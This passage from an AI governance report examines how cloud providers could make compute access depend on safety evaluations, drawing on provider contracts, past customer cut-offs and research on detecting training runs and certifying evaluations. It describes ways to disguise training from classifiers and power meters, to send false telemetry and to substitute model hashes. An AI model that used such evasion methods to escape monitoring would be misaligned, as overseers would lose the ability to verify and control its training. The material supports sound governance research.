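5. If something looks wrong, Google's staff may ask the customer to explain. A customer that does not fix the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, can lose access to the models or to Google Cloud altogether.

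A reseller must put equivalent duties into its own customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them directly. Otherwise a customer could avoid the monitoring by buying through a reseller. A staged safety condition would need a similar clause for the same reason.

According to Google's documentation, the designated models include every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and four families of OpenAI models. Recent versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet count only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic requires customers to share the stored data with it as well, so it seems to want the monitoring at least as much as Google does. Some developers let approved projects opt out.

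Google's own models are not on the list. A separate set of rules for "Google Frontier Models" covers one version of Gemini 4 Argon that has looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses for that model too, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff do not review them by default if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. For its other models, Google may log prompts when automated checks flag suspicious activity, but customers with a master agreement are exempt by default.

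A company that trains a model on rented Google chips must accept the addendum only if it also uses one of the designated models. Even then, the company does not have to evaluate anything. After granting access, Google checks how the company uses a finished model that someone else built.

Google could reuse part of the mechanism. Google decides what counts as Advanced AI, so it could perhaps apply the label to very large clusters of chips and require developers to accept extra terms before renting them. But reading prompts and outputs would be little use for checking a training run, so Google would have to write a new check and decide what evidence to require.

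### Access that customers have to ask for

A quota caps how much of a service an account can use, such as the number of accelerators of a given type. Customers who need more have to request it. AWS forbids customers to get around its quotas, and its Service Terms require the information in a request for a higher quota to be accurate, complete and not misleading. A provider could therefore add a question about safety tests to the request form, and a false answer would breach the contract.

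This would be more likely to affect a fast-growing start-up than a frontier developer, whose order form already commits the provider to supplying a certain number of machines. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be an order-form term under which the provider released the machines in batches.

Expiry dates are another possible checkpoint. Microsoft sells Azure Capacity Blocks, which reserve machines for one day to six months. The customer pays in advance, and Microsoft removes the customer from the machines when the block ends. If a developer divided a ninety-day run into three blocks, the provider could ask for a safety report before selling each new block, without interrupting anything the developer had paid for. The developer would prefer a single long block, since another customer might take the machines between blocks.

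Limits on one customer achieve little if that customer can get machines from another. ConductAtlas reports that AWS changed its terms in July 2026 to forbid the resale of certain reserved capacity. AWS can cancel the reservation or shut down the machines if it merely suspects resale. Because the change concerns rented machines, it is a useful example of a strict infrastructure rule that does not require AWS to read the customer's data.

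Microsoft's Limited Access Services have the most extensive customer checks. These services include facial recognition, custom synthetic voices and any AI model Microsoft chooses to designate. A customer has to register, meet Microsoft's criteria and use the service only for the purposes on its registration form. Microsoft can later ask the customer to confirm that the information is still correct, and the customer must reply within ten business days. If Microsoft needs more information, the customer has thirty business days to cooperate.

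A customer that stops meeting the criteria normally gets twelve months' notice before it loses the service, though Microsoft can act sooner for security, legal or performance reasons. If the customer breaks the terms, for example by using the service for an undeclared purpose, Microsoft can suspend its access without notice.

This has nearly all the parts of a staged condition. The request is the trigger, the application is the check, the customer's statements are the evidence, and refusal is the consequence. But Microsoft checks who the customer is and how it plans to use an existing service. A developer could pass such a check honestly and still train a model with abilities nobody expected.

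According to Microsoft's Limited Access guidance, customers also need approval to turn a model's content filters partly or fully off. Any customer can adjust how strict the filters are, but only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to turn them off. Some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. Microsoft therefore requires more checks for riskier requests, which is also the idea behind staged conditions.

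AWS has reviewed customers' plans in a less formal way. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that experts at AWS analysed proposed uses that might conflict with its acceptable use policy, and that it had turned down some customers.

### Checks before a model enters the catalogue

A provider that sells access to another company's model could test the model before listing it. The review Microsoft has described is mainly a security check. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft examines selected models for malicious code, vulnerabilities and signs of tampering before customers can use them on Foundry, its platform for AI models. This is sensible because a downloaded model can carry harmful code, like any other software. But a model could pass all these scans and still give effective instructions for making a pathogen.

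Microsoft has at least sometimes relied on a model's developer to test for dangerous abilities. In a launch post for one model on Foundry, Microsoft pointed to the alignment and safety evaluations that the developer planned to publish, and described its own contribution as security, content filtering, monitoring and similar controls. This division of work is reasonable if the developer's evaluations are good, but the controls Microsoft described would not make up for poor ones.

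The contracts also pass on the model developer's rules. Customers who use xAI's Grok models on Foundry must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and Microsoft's terms allow xAI to enforce it against them directly. Oracle's service descriptions for buyers of its cloud credits include xAI's policy and six licences for Meta's Llama models as appendices. Customers who use third-party AI within Oracle's own services may also have to accept separate terms. These rules govern users' behaviour and are not evidence that the cloud provider tested the model.

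The Llama terms on Foundry do contain a measurable trigger. A customer is not authorised to use certain Llama models if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the previous calendar month. This restriction is unrelated to safety and is presumably meant to stop Meta's largest competitors from using its models freely. Still, it shows that a developer can attach a numerical threshold to a model and have a cloud provider include it in the contract.

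For some models, the owner also decides who can use them. In January 2026 a Microsoft employee, vaidyas (2026), announced that Foundry would offer "gated" models from Hugging Face, which users must request and receive approval to use. Like Anthropic's cyber programme on Google Cloud, this process checks the user but does not assess the model.

In other arrangements the cloud provider does even less. Microsoft treats third-party models in its Azure Machine Learning catalogue as non-Microsoft products, covered by their makers' licences. With Claude Platform on AWS, customers pay through AWS, but Anthropic processes their data outside AWS and applies its own policies. A condition that AWS imposed on models running on its own machines would not necessarily apply to that service.

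### Why rented machines come with fewer duties

These public terms impose many more duties to test and accept monitoring on customers of managed model services than on customers who rent infrastructure. However, AWS can terminate a customer of any service on 30 days' notice, so those who rent machines from AWS depend on it just as much, even though they owe it little information about their models.

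The main reason is probably what the provider can see. When the provider runs the model, every prompt passes through its software, so an automated check is easy to add. On rented machines, the customer runs the software, and AWS has promised not to access the customer's content. Customers value that promise because an AI developer would be unlikely to put its most valuable secrets on a competitor's machines if the competitor reserved the right to read them.

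The provider also sells a managed model as its own service, which puts its reputation and some of its money at risk. AWS and Microsoft agree to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what their AI services produce. Microsoft's protection applies only if the customer has left the safety systems intact and, where those systems are configurable, has put in place all the safeguards Microsoft requires.

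That is a condition precedent, but a customer that fails to meet it loses legal protection while keeping the service. A cloud provider could use a similar condition, offering better liability terms to developers that supply an independent evaluation. Developers could keep using their chips during the evaluation, but those that did not value the protection could ignore the condition.

With managed services, developers such as Anthropic and xAI also have reasons to control how customers use their models, and the cloud provider passes their demands on. A developer that rents machines to train a model is itself the customer, so it is unlikely to ask the provider to impose duties on it.

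Providers may also be wary of becoming responsible for the result. When AWS's consultants help a customer build an AI system, the Service Terms make the customer solely responsible for testing it, deciding whether it is ready to deploy and managing the "deployment gates". Since AWS declines to judge a system its own staff helped build, it will probably be reluctant to judge a frontier model it has never seen.

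AWS can check models that customers fine-tune on Bedrock because it runs the software. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a fine-tuning job fails if automated tests find that the customer's model gives responses that conflict with the original developer's licence or policies. AWS may still charge for the job. The check therefore happens at a defined point and has an immediate consequence for the customer.

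The check covers only adaptations of existing models, tests only for conflict with the original developer's rules, and relies on AWS controlling both the training process and the finished copy. If a customer downloaded an open model and fine-tuned it on rented AWS machines, AWS would not hold a finished model to test. It would need the customer to provide a copy or somebody else's report.

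## Earlier cases of cloud providers setting conditions and cutting customers off

A provider's power to suspend a customer helps the proposal only if the provider is willing to use it. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. Both companies acted after concluding that the customer had broken the rules. Under a staged safety condition, the customer's model would have to pass a safety check before the customer got more service. The closest precedent for this requirement is a board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2021 to review new models before release.

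### Amazon and Parler

Parler, which presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible, had run on AWS since June 2018. It grew quickly around the 2020 presidential election, and AWS received reports that Parler was leaving up posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump rioted at the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and Parler said installations of its app then rose by 355%. Parler blamed the surge for a backlog of some 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On 9 January, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January, and the site went offline that night.

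Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described these events in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), which refused to make AWS restore the service. Parler's main contractual argument was that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix a breach before ending the agreement. One clause did provide for this, but the next let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and another section let it suspend immediately if it determined that Parler was in breach. AWS could therefore skip the 30 days, and Rothstein concluded that Parler was unlikely to win on this point.

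A developer negotiating a staged condition should look for the same combination of clauses. Even if the parties spend weeks agreeing how long an evaluator can take, a general suspension clause might still let the provider stop the machines.

AWS's rule was also very broad. Its acceptable use policy at the time prohibited "otherwise objectionable" content, and the agreement made Parler responsible for what its users posted. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules, so Rothstein did not have to decide a difficult case. A developer whose model had failed a safety evaluation would probably argue that the test was flawed, and a court would have to hear evidence about that. Rothstein's ruling was also preliminary. She made it before the parties had exchanged evidence, and she did not dismiss Parler's claims.

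Parler also alleged that AWS had cut it off to help Twitter, but Rothstein found almost no evidence of this. AWS had signed a contract to host Twitter's main service but had not yet started. Parler could not show that the two companies had agreed to cut it off, and the antitrust law it relied on requires an agreement. An AI developer might find it easier to raise suspicion, because the largest cloud companies train their own models and have invested in some of their customers. It would still have to prove that the provider had conspired with a rival, or bring a different legal claim.

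Parler told the court that the shutdown threatened it with extinction, but admitted that money could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an immediate order. A developer with idle chips would have a similar problem, since its losses are fairly easy to state in dollars. It might eventually win damages, but they would not restart its training run. Rothstein also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content.

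On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones website on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). The cut-off therefore seriously damaged Parler for at least the first ten days.

AWS based its decision on its own policy, although public events clearly affected the timing. AWS said it had been raising concerns with Parler for weeks, but it suspended the service only after the riot, which it cited in its email as a reason to expect more violence. But Parler's officers said AWS's messages during those weeks had led them to believe it wanted to expand the relationship. A staged condition could prevent such a misunderstanding by setting a date and listing what the customer had to deliver.

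### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence agency comparable to America's National Security Agency. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit had been storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure for an entire population's calls.

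Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy. On 25 September it said it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

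That was 50 days after the Guardian's report and about three years after the storage began. Fifty days is more than half of the ninety-day training run in the earlier worked example, so a provider that took this long to investigate a suspected breach by an AI developer might well not finish until after the model was complete.

Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' content, which limited its investigation. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. He said the evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

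Some of those business records presumably existed during the first review, but the investigators may have missed their significance because nobody had yet told them what to look for. A cloud provider could have the same difficulty with an AI developer. The provider's bills might show a very large job on thousands of chips without giving anyone a reason to ask whether the developer had skipped a safety test.

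*Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's follow-up story, reports that the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft had finished. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. CBS News reported that neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the Guardian's request for comment. Israeli military officials later told local media that the unit had backed up its data and suffered no operational damage. They had reason to play down the loss, but the quick move is consistent with their account.

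An AI model would be much easier to move. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and the other data needed to resume training might bring the total to around 16. A developer that expected the provider to refuse more compute could copy its latest saved model elsewhere in advance. To continue training, it would then need tens of thousands of linked AI chips, which are harder to find than storage.

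Microsoft disabled particular defence ministry subscriptions but continued to provide the ministry with other software and services, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A staged condition could be equally narrow, letting the provider shut off the cluster that is training a new model while leaving on the machines that serve the developer's existing customers.

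Microsoft enforced its own ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians under pressure from journalists, employees and some investors. Protesters occupied Smith's office in late August, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). But in December, shareholders voted down a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks were working.

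Microsoft nevertheless plans to strengthen the reviews it carries out before signing national security contracts and to reconsider what should trigger further checks, according to its final account of the affair, published in 2026. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel. These changes move some of the checking earlier, but the reviews concern how a customer will use Microsoft's technology and would not measure what an AI model can do.

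Microsoft has sometimes reviewed individual requests before deciding whether to help. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages, outside its normal commercial terms, approving some requests and refusing others. A provider can therefore review a small number of sensitive requests one at a time, at least when the help is exceptional and the customer has no contractual right to it.

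### How consistently companies enforce their rules

The Parler and Unit 8200 cases were both front-page news, so they are poor evidence of what happens when a customer's breach gets no publicity. Better evidence would compare the number of breaches with the number of suspensions. The nearest available figures come from companies that develop AI models, and they measure disclosure rather than breaches or suspensions.

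*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibitions. The developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Klyman's companion post of the same name cites a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, in which three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users a justification when enforcing them. The figures are old, and most of the 30 companies do not rent out computing power. A company could also enforce its rules carefully without publicly describing how.

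Published rules may not apply to every customer. Klyman notes that a weapons manufacturer might negotiate a private contract allowing it to use a model in ways that the public policy forbids. Regulators and the public would then have a false impression of how companies were using the model. Similarly, a provider could advertise a staged safety condition but waive it in a confidential contract with its largest customer, and outsiders would have no easy way to find out.

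Stricter enforcement can also hinder safety testing. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a tester has to ask it to, and an automated monitor may treat that request as abuse. Klyman cites research by Longpre and colleagues on seven major developers, none of which had a comprehensive exemption for independent researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. A cloud contract that required outside evaluations would need such an exemption, or the provider might suspend the evaluator's account for running the required tests.

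Even an unenforced rule may have some effect. Klyman argues that most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy anyway. This is plausible for frontier developers, which have lawyers to read the contract and reputations to protect, but less so when compliance costs millions of dollars a day.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that many cloud and AI companies say they support human rights assessments when vetting customers but do little to act on them. It says these assessments too often provide no meaningful accountability when a customer or contract falls short. But it sees the events at Microsoft, including the reported departure of the head of the company's Israeli business, as a sign that some accountability is possible.

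### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and a major supplier of its computing power, and it uses OpenAI's models in its own products. In a paper for Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described how the two companies reviewed new models through their joint Deployment Safety Board. They set up this process in 2021, before any government required one.

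When a model reached a capability threshold that the companies had defined together, the board reviewed it before its first release or its use in another product. Teams prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The records also included outside evaluations "as appropriate". The board examined the model's capabilities and its safeguards. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product built on the model. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

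The review Microsoft described was close to a staged safety condition, with a defined stage, a trigger, a check and a body of evidence. It was less clear what would happen if the board objected. Microsoft said the review had to take place before release, but did not describe a right to withhold computing power. The threshold also applied to deployment, so OpenAI could finish training a model before the board had to consider it.

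Microsoft reportedly bypassed this process at least once. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, which reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users did not know about it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. This is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, because the review could have taken place between the Indian test and the model's general release in 2023.

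The proposal for staged conditions assumes that the developer will be tempted to move too fast and the provider will restrain it. If the report is accurate, the roles were reversed in India, where Microsoft had a powerful new model it could use to improve its search engine. A clause that only let Microsoft withhold computing power from OpenAI would not have prevented the test. The contract would also have needed to bar Microsoft from using the model before the review was complete, and to give OpenAI or an outside body a way to enforce this.

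At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer similarly alleged that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. The California outlet Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness, who was not there to establish whether this had happened, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct if it had. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict does not necessarily settle whether the allegation was true. The allegation is much weaker evidence than The New Yorker's investigation.

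Microsoft has continued to review OpenAI's models before selling access to them. In its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft says it oversaw every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release in Phi, its own family of models. Its pre-deployment work included red teaming (adversarial testing), which goes further than the malware scans Microsoft has described for some other companies' models. Microsoft is still deciding which finished models to offer, which it can do without interrupting anyone's training run.

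### How similar a frontier safety evaluation would be

These earlier cases differ from one another, and from a safety evaluation, in how clear the rule was, who supplied the evidence and what the provider would lose by refusing.

| Case | Rule | Source of the evidence | What refusal put at stake for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | Ban on "otherwise objectionable" content | Complaints and public posts | The business of one social network |
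| Unit 8200 | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Journalists' sources, then Microsoft's own records | Some of the defence ministry's subscriptions |
| Deployment Safety Board | Capability thresholds set by Microsoft and OpenAI | Teams at both companies, with some outside testing | Delays to Microsoft's own products |
| Evaluation of a frontier model | Limits agreed in the contract | The developer, an auditor or government testers | Possibly one of the provider's largest contracts |

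AWS and Microsoft could enforce broadly worded rules because the breaches were so large. An archive of a whole population's phone calls, for example, clearly counts as mass surveillance even without a precise definition. Test results for an AI model will often be less decisive. A contract might require extra safeguards if a model completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If the model completes 22%, the developer could reasonably question whether two of the tasks were too easy or whether a second run would give a different score. The provider would have to stop an expensive training run over a disagreement that most of the public would never hear about.

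A staged condition could make better use of outside experts than the earlier cases did. No independent certifier checked Parler or Unit 8200 before they received service. Microsoft hired Covington only after the Guardian's story, and Covington could not look at the unit's data. An evaluator named in an AI contract could have access to the model from the start, with the developer's consent, and would know in advance what to test. That would avoid much of the guesswork in Microsoft's two reviews.

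The cut-offs are weak evidence of how a provider would treat a customer it could not easily replace. AWS lost one social network, and Microsoft kept much of its business with the Israeli defence ministry. Frontier developers, by contrast, have signed cloud contracts worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The Indian test is perhaps more informative, because Microsoft had a large commercial interest in the outcome and reportedly went ahead without the safety board's approval.

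AWS and Microsoft also depended on outsiders to alert them to the problem. People could read Parler's posts, and intelligence sources talked to reporters about the phone calls. A training run produces nothing the public can see, and an unreleased model has no users to complain about it. The people most likely to notice a skipped test work for the developer. Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel is for its own employees, so a provider that wanted to hear from a developer's staff would have to negotiate a similar channel in the cloud contract, along with protection for anyone who used it.

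## Whether a provider can tell that a check is due and has been done

To apply a staged safety condition, a provider has to know when the customer reaches a trigger, whether the required evaluation then took place on the right model, and how the model did. Providers already collect most of what they need to detect the trigger. Verifying the evaluation and its result is much harder, because the evidence is inside software that the provider has promised not to inspect.

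### What the provider can see

When a provider rents out infrastructure, its most reliable record is the bill, which lists the chips a customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider the bill very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Other measurements give more information about the work itself but are easier to disguise.

| Information | What it can reveal | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
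|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working together on one job | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity inside each machine, such as how busy the chips and their memory are | What kind of calculation is under way | Some providers do | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
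| Code, data and weights | Which model it is and what the customer is doing with it | No | Does not arise |

The provider also meters the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A large training run exchanges little data with the internet, while a public chatbot exchanges data with it constantly.

The customer's bill shows the upper limit on the size of any training run, but a customer with 40,000 chips for 90 days could train one very large model or a dozen smaller ones, or use the chips to answer requests. A contract could avoid much of this uncertainty by counting every chip-hour on a large cluster towards the trigger unless the customer declares another use and can support the claim. The provider would then need only its billing system to know when a check was due, but a company using its chips to answer requests would have to document that use.

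This default would not help with triggers such as a planned release. A jump in outside traffic might reveal the release, but only afterward. For such triggers, the provider depends on the developer to notify it.

### Recognising a training run

Workload classification becomes useful when the provider doubts what a customer has told it. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to have a recognisable pattern: tens of thousands of chips, fairly steady use of them, regular exchanges between machines and little outside traffic. They outline a process in four steps:

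1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. There may be only a few.
2. It collects data from known jobs on those configurations, perhaps pooling examples with other providers.
3. It sets technical thresholds for each category of job, or trains a classifier to recognise them, and tests the method on the examples.
4. When a customer wants one of these configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and collects a declaration of the intended use. It then runs the classifier to see whether the job matches the declaration, and investigates if the answer is unclear.

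The main evidence for the third step came from a research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Classifiers trained on the data distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

Heim and colleagues doubted that this result would hold in a commercial cloud. Researchers had run most of the jobs, so the software and data were probably more uniform than a provider would encounter. The jobs also used few hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

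Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when few jobs are frontier training runs. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. On average, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 training runs and 49.5 of the 990 other jobs. Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged jobs, about one in six, would be frontier training runs.

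The provider can improve these odds without a better classifier. If it uses its billing records to exclude every job too small to matter, perhaps 40 jobs remain, including the same 10 training runs. The classifier would then raise 9.5 true alarms and 1.5 false ones, so about six in seven alarms would be right. Very few customers can rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could telephone all of them.

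### What the 2026 experiments added

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated twenty technical mechanisms for readiness. Ansari judged billing records ready to use, and workload classification ready if customers cooperated. Ansari found no systematic test of classifiers against customers trying to fool them and no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but researchers supplied both within seven months.

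Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 kinds of job on nine models of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. At those rates, about one in four flagged jobs in the 1,000-job example would be training, which is better than one in six but still a poor basis for cutting off a customer.

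The classifier was also tested over five rounds on training jobs disguised using twenty families of methods, and it was retrained after each round. Accuracy fell considerably on the hardest disguises, which came from an evader who had studied the classifier. It held up well on jobs that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because frontier training always does. Accuracy held up because learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much calculation as running the text through the model, and a developer cannot skip the extra work without giving up the learning.

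The ordinary training jobs in the study were supervised training, fine-tuning and two ways of splitting training among chips. They did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Developers now use it heavily, and a model that spends most of its time producing answers may look more like a deployed one.

The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the underlying machine. On a bare metal service, the kind CoreWeave sells to OpenAI, the customer typically also runs the operating system and could perhaps send the provider false readings.

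A meter outside the machine avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier used these to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable moment was when the chip updated the model's weights, because power use briefly dropped.

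They also tried four disguises, each of which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. With the smallest slowdown, the ninety-day run in the earlier worked example would take about 125 days. Hiding from the meter would delay the model by more than a month, longer than the three weeks or so that a late evaluation might add. A developer that only wanted to save time would do better to take the test, though one that expected to fail might still prefer to hide.

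Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, moved the measurement out to the building's electricity supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues tracked it with a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

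Each of those judgements covered five minutes. There are 288 such periods in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the problem by combining a day's readings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, they still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. That disguise also made learning less efficient, so in small-scale training the developer needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

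Combining readings does not prevent false alarms from a harmless job with a similar rhythm, which will set off the alarm all day. The data in this study came from a simulation. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Nobody has yet published a test on a real cluster of tens of thousands of chips with a customer trying to avoid detection. Still, the results suggest that even a landlord with no access to the machines could notice large-scale training from the electricity supply.

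### Declarations and spot checks

A classifier works better as a check on what customers declare than as a general search for suspicious jobs. The provider doesn't need to detect a training run that the customer has already declared. If the customer declared something else and the classifier flags the job as training, the provider has a specific reason to ask questions.

The provider could also check declarations at random. Suppose it selects one in ten large jobs each week and asks the customer for supporting evidence. A ninety-day run lasts about thirteen weeks, so the chance that it is selected at least once is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. This would deter a developer with a reputation to lose, provided the follow-up required more than signing a form.

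Avellar and Grunewald assess two kinds of follow-up for export controls. The first, which they rate as low in effectiveness, compares a customer's declared use with its known line of business. This might expose a small trading company that claimed to need 30,000 chips for weather forecasting, but it would be little use with a frontier developer, whose business is training models. The second, which they rate as medium, is an audit of how much computing capacity cloud providers have supplied to each customer. Audits are more intrusive, but they also check the provider's own account, which matters if the provider does not want to notice that a large customer has passed a threshold.

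All of this evidence shows only that training is happening and roughly how much. A provider cannot tell from the bill or the power supply whether two months of training produced one model or two, or whether the customer has moved part of the work to another provider. For a known frontier developer on a long contract, the evidence is probably still enough to decide when a check is due.

### Why an evaluation is invisible from outside

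Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a provider could not verify whether a customer had run a particular evaluation without seeing the customer's code or data. An evaluation is ordinary inference, in which the model receives questions and produces answers, so a thousand questions about nerve agents use about as much electricity as a thousand about cooking.

The provider also could not tell which model had answered. A developer might have two versions of a model, one that refuses dangerous requests and one that does not. If both have the same design and the same number of weights, the chips do practically the same calculations for each word. The versions differ only in the values of their weights, which the provider cannot read.

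Heim and colleagues suggested that confidential computing might eventually solve this. It runs a program in an enclave, a sealed part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip can also certify which software is in the enclave by using hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a single weight in a model would produce a completely different hash.

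Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe systems of this kind. Combined and adapted to a cloud contract, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
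2. As the enclave starts, the machine hashes each layer of software before running it, from the operating system up to the evaluation program. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The chip signs a report of the measurements. The report includes a new encryption key for this enclave and a random number chosen by whoever is checking, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The developer and the evaluator each verify the signature and compare the measurements with the values they expect. If the source code is public, they can build the software themselves to find out what those values should be.
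5. If everything matches, the developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its tests, both encrypted. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. The enclave runs the tests. It then produces a signed certificate with the result and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
7. The cloud provider verifies the signature and compares the model's hash with the one it expects. It never sees the weights or the questions.

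The last step works only if the provider has a trustworthy hash to compare. If the hash comes from the developer, the developer can still pass off a less dangerous model as the one in training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes taking hashes inside an enclave during training, evaluation and deployment and checking that they match. Someone could also repeat part of the training run and check that it produces the same weights. The report rates the feasibility of this as medium and estimates that it would take one to four years.

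Even an honest developer would have trouble keeping the hashes the same. Weights change at every step of training, so a certificate for a copy saved on day 21 does not cover the model on day 22. Developers also often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash too. Schnabl and colleagues compress the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the original to the smaller version. A contract would need a similar rule for bug fixes and minor updates, or every small change would require a new evaluation.

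### Prototypes of certified evaluations

The first trials were tiny. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute on a test that hid the model from the institute and the biology questions from Anthropic. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), certificates from the enclave proved that it ran only the evaluation code both sides had approved, and the run took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, and Trask and colleagues report that the test used five rows of data.

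Schnabl and colleagues built a more complete system at the University of Cambridge. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in an enclave on AWS and tested it with 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave could not use a GPU, so the model ran more than 100 times slower than on an ordinary GPU. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by 21.7, and using the enclave roughly doubled it again.

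Fitting the model into memory also required compressing it. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Compression would be a serious flaw in a test for dangerous abilities, because the certified result would come from a weaker copy of the model.

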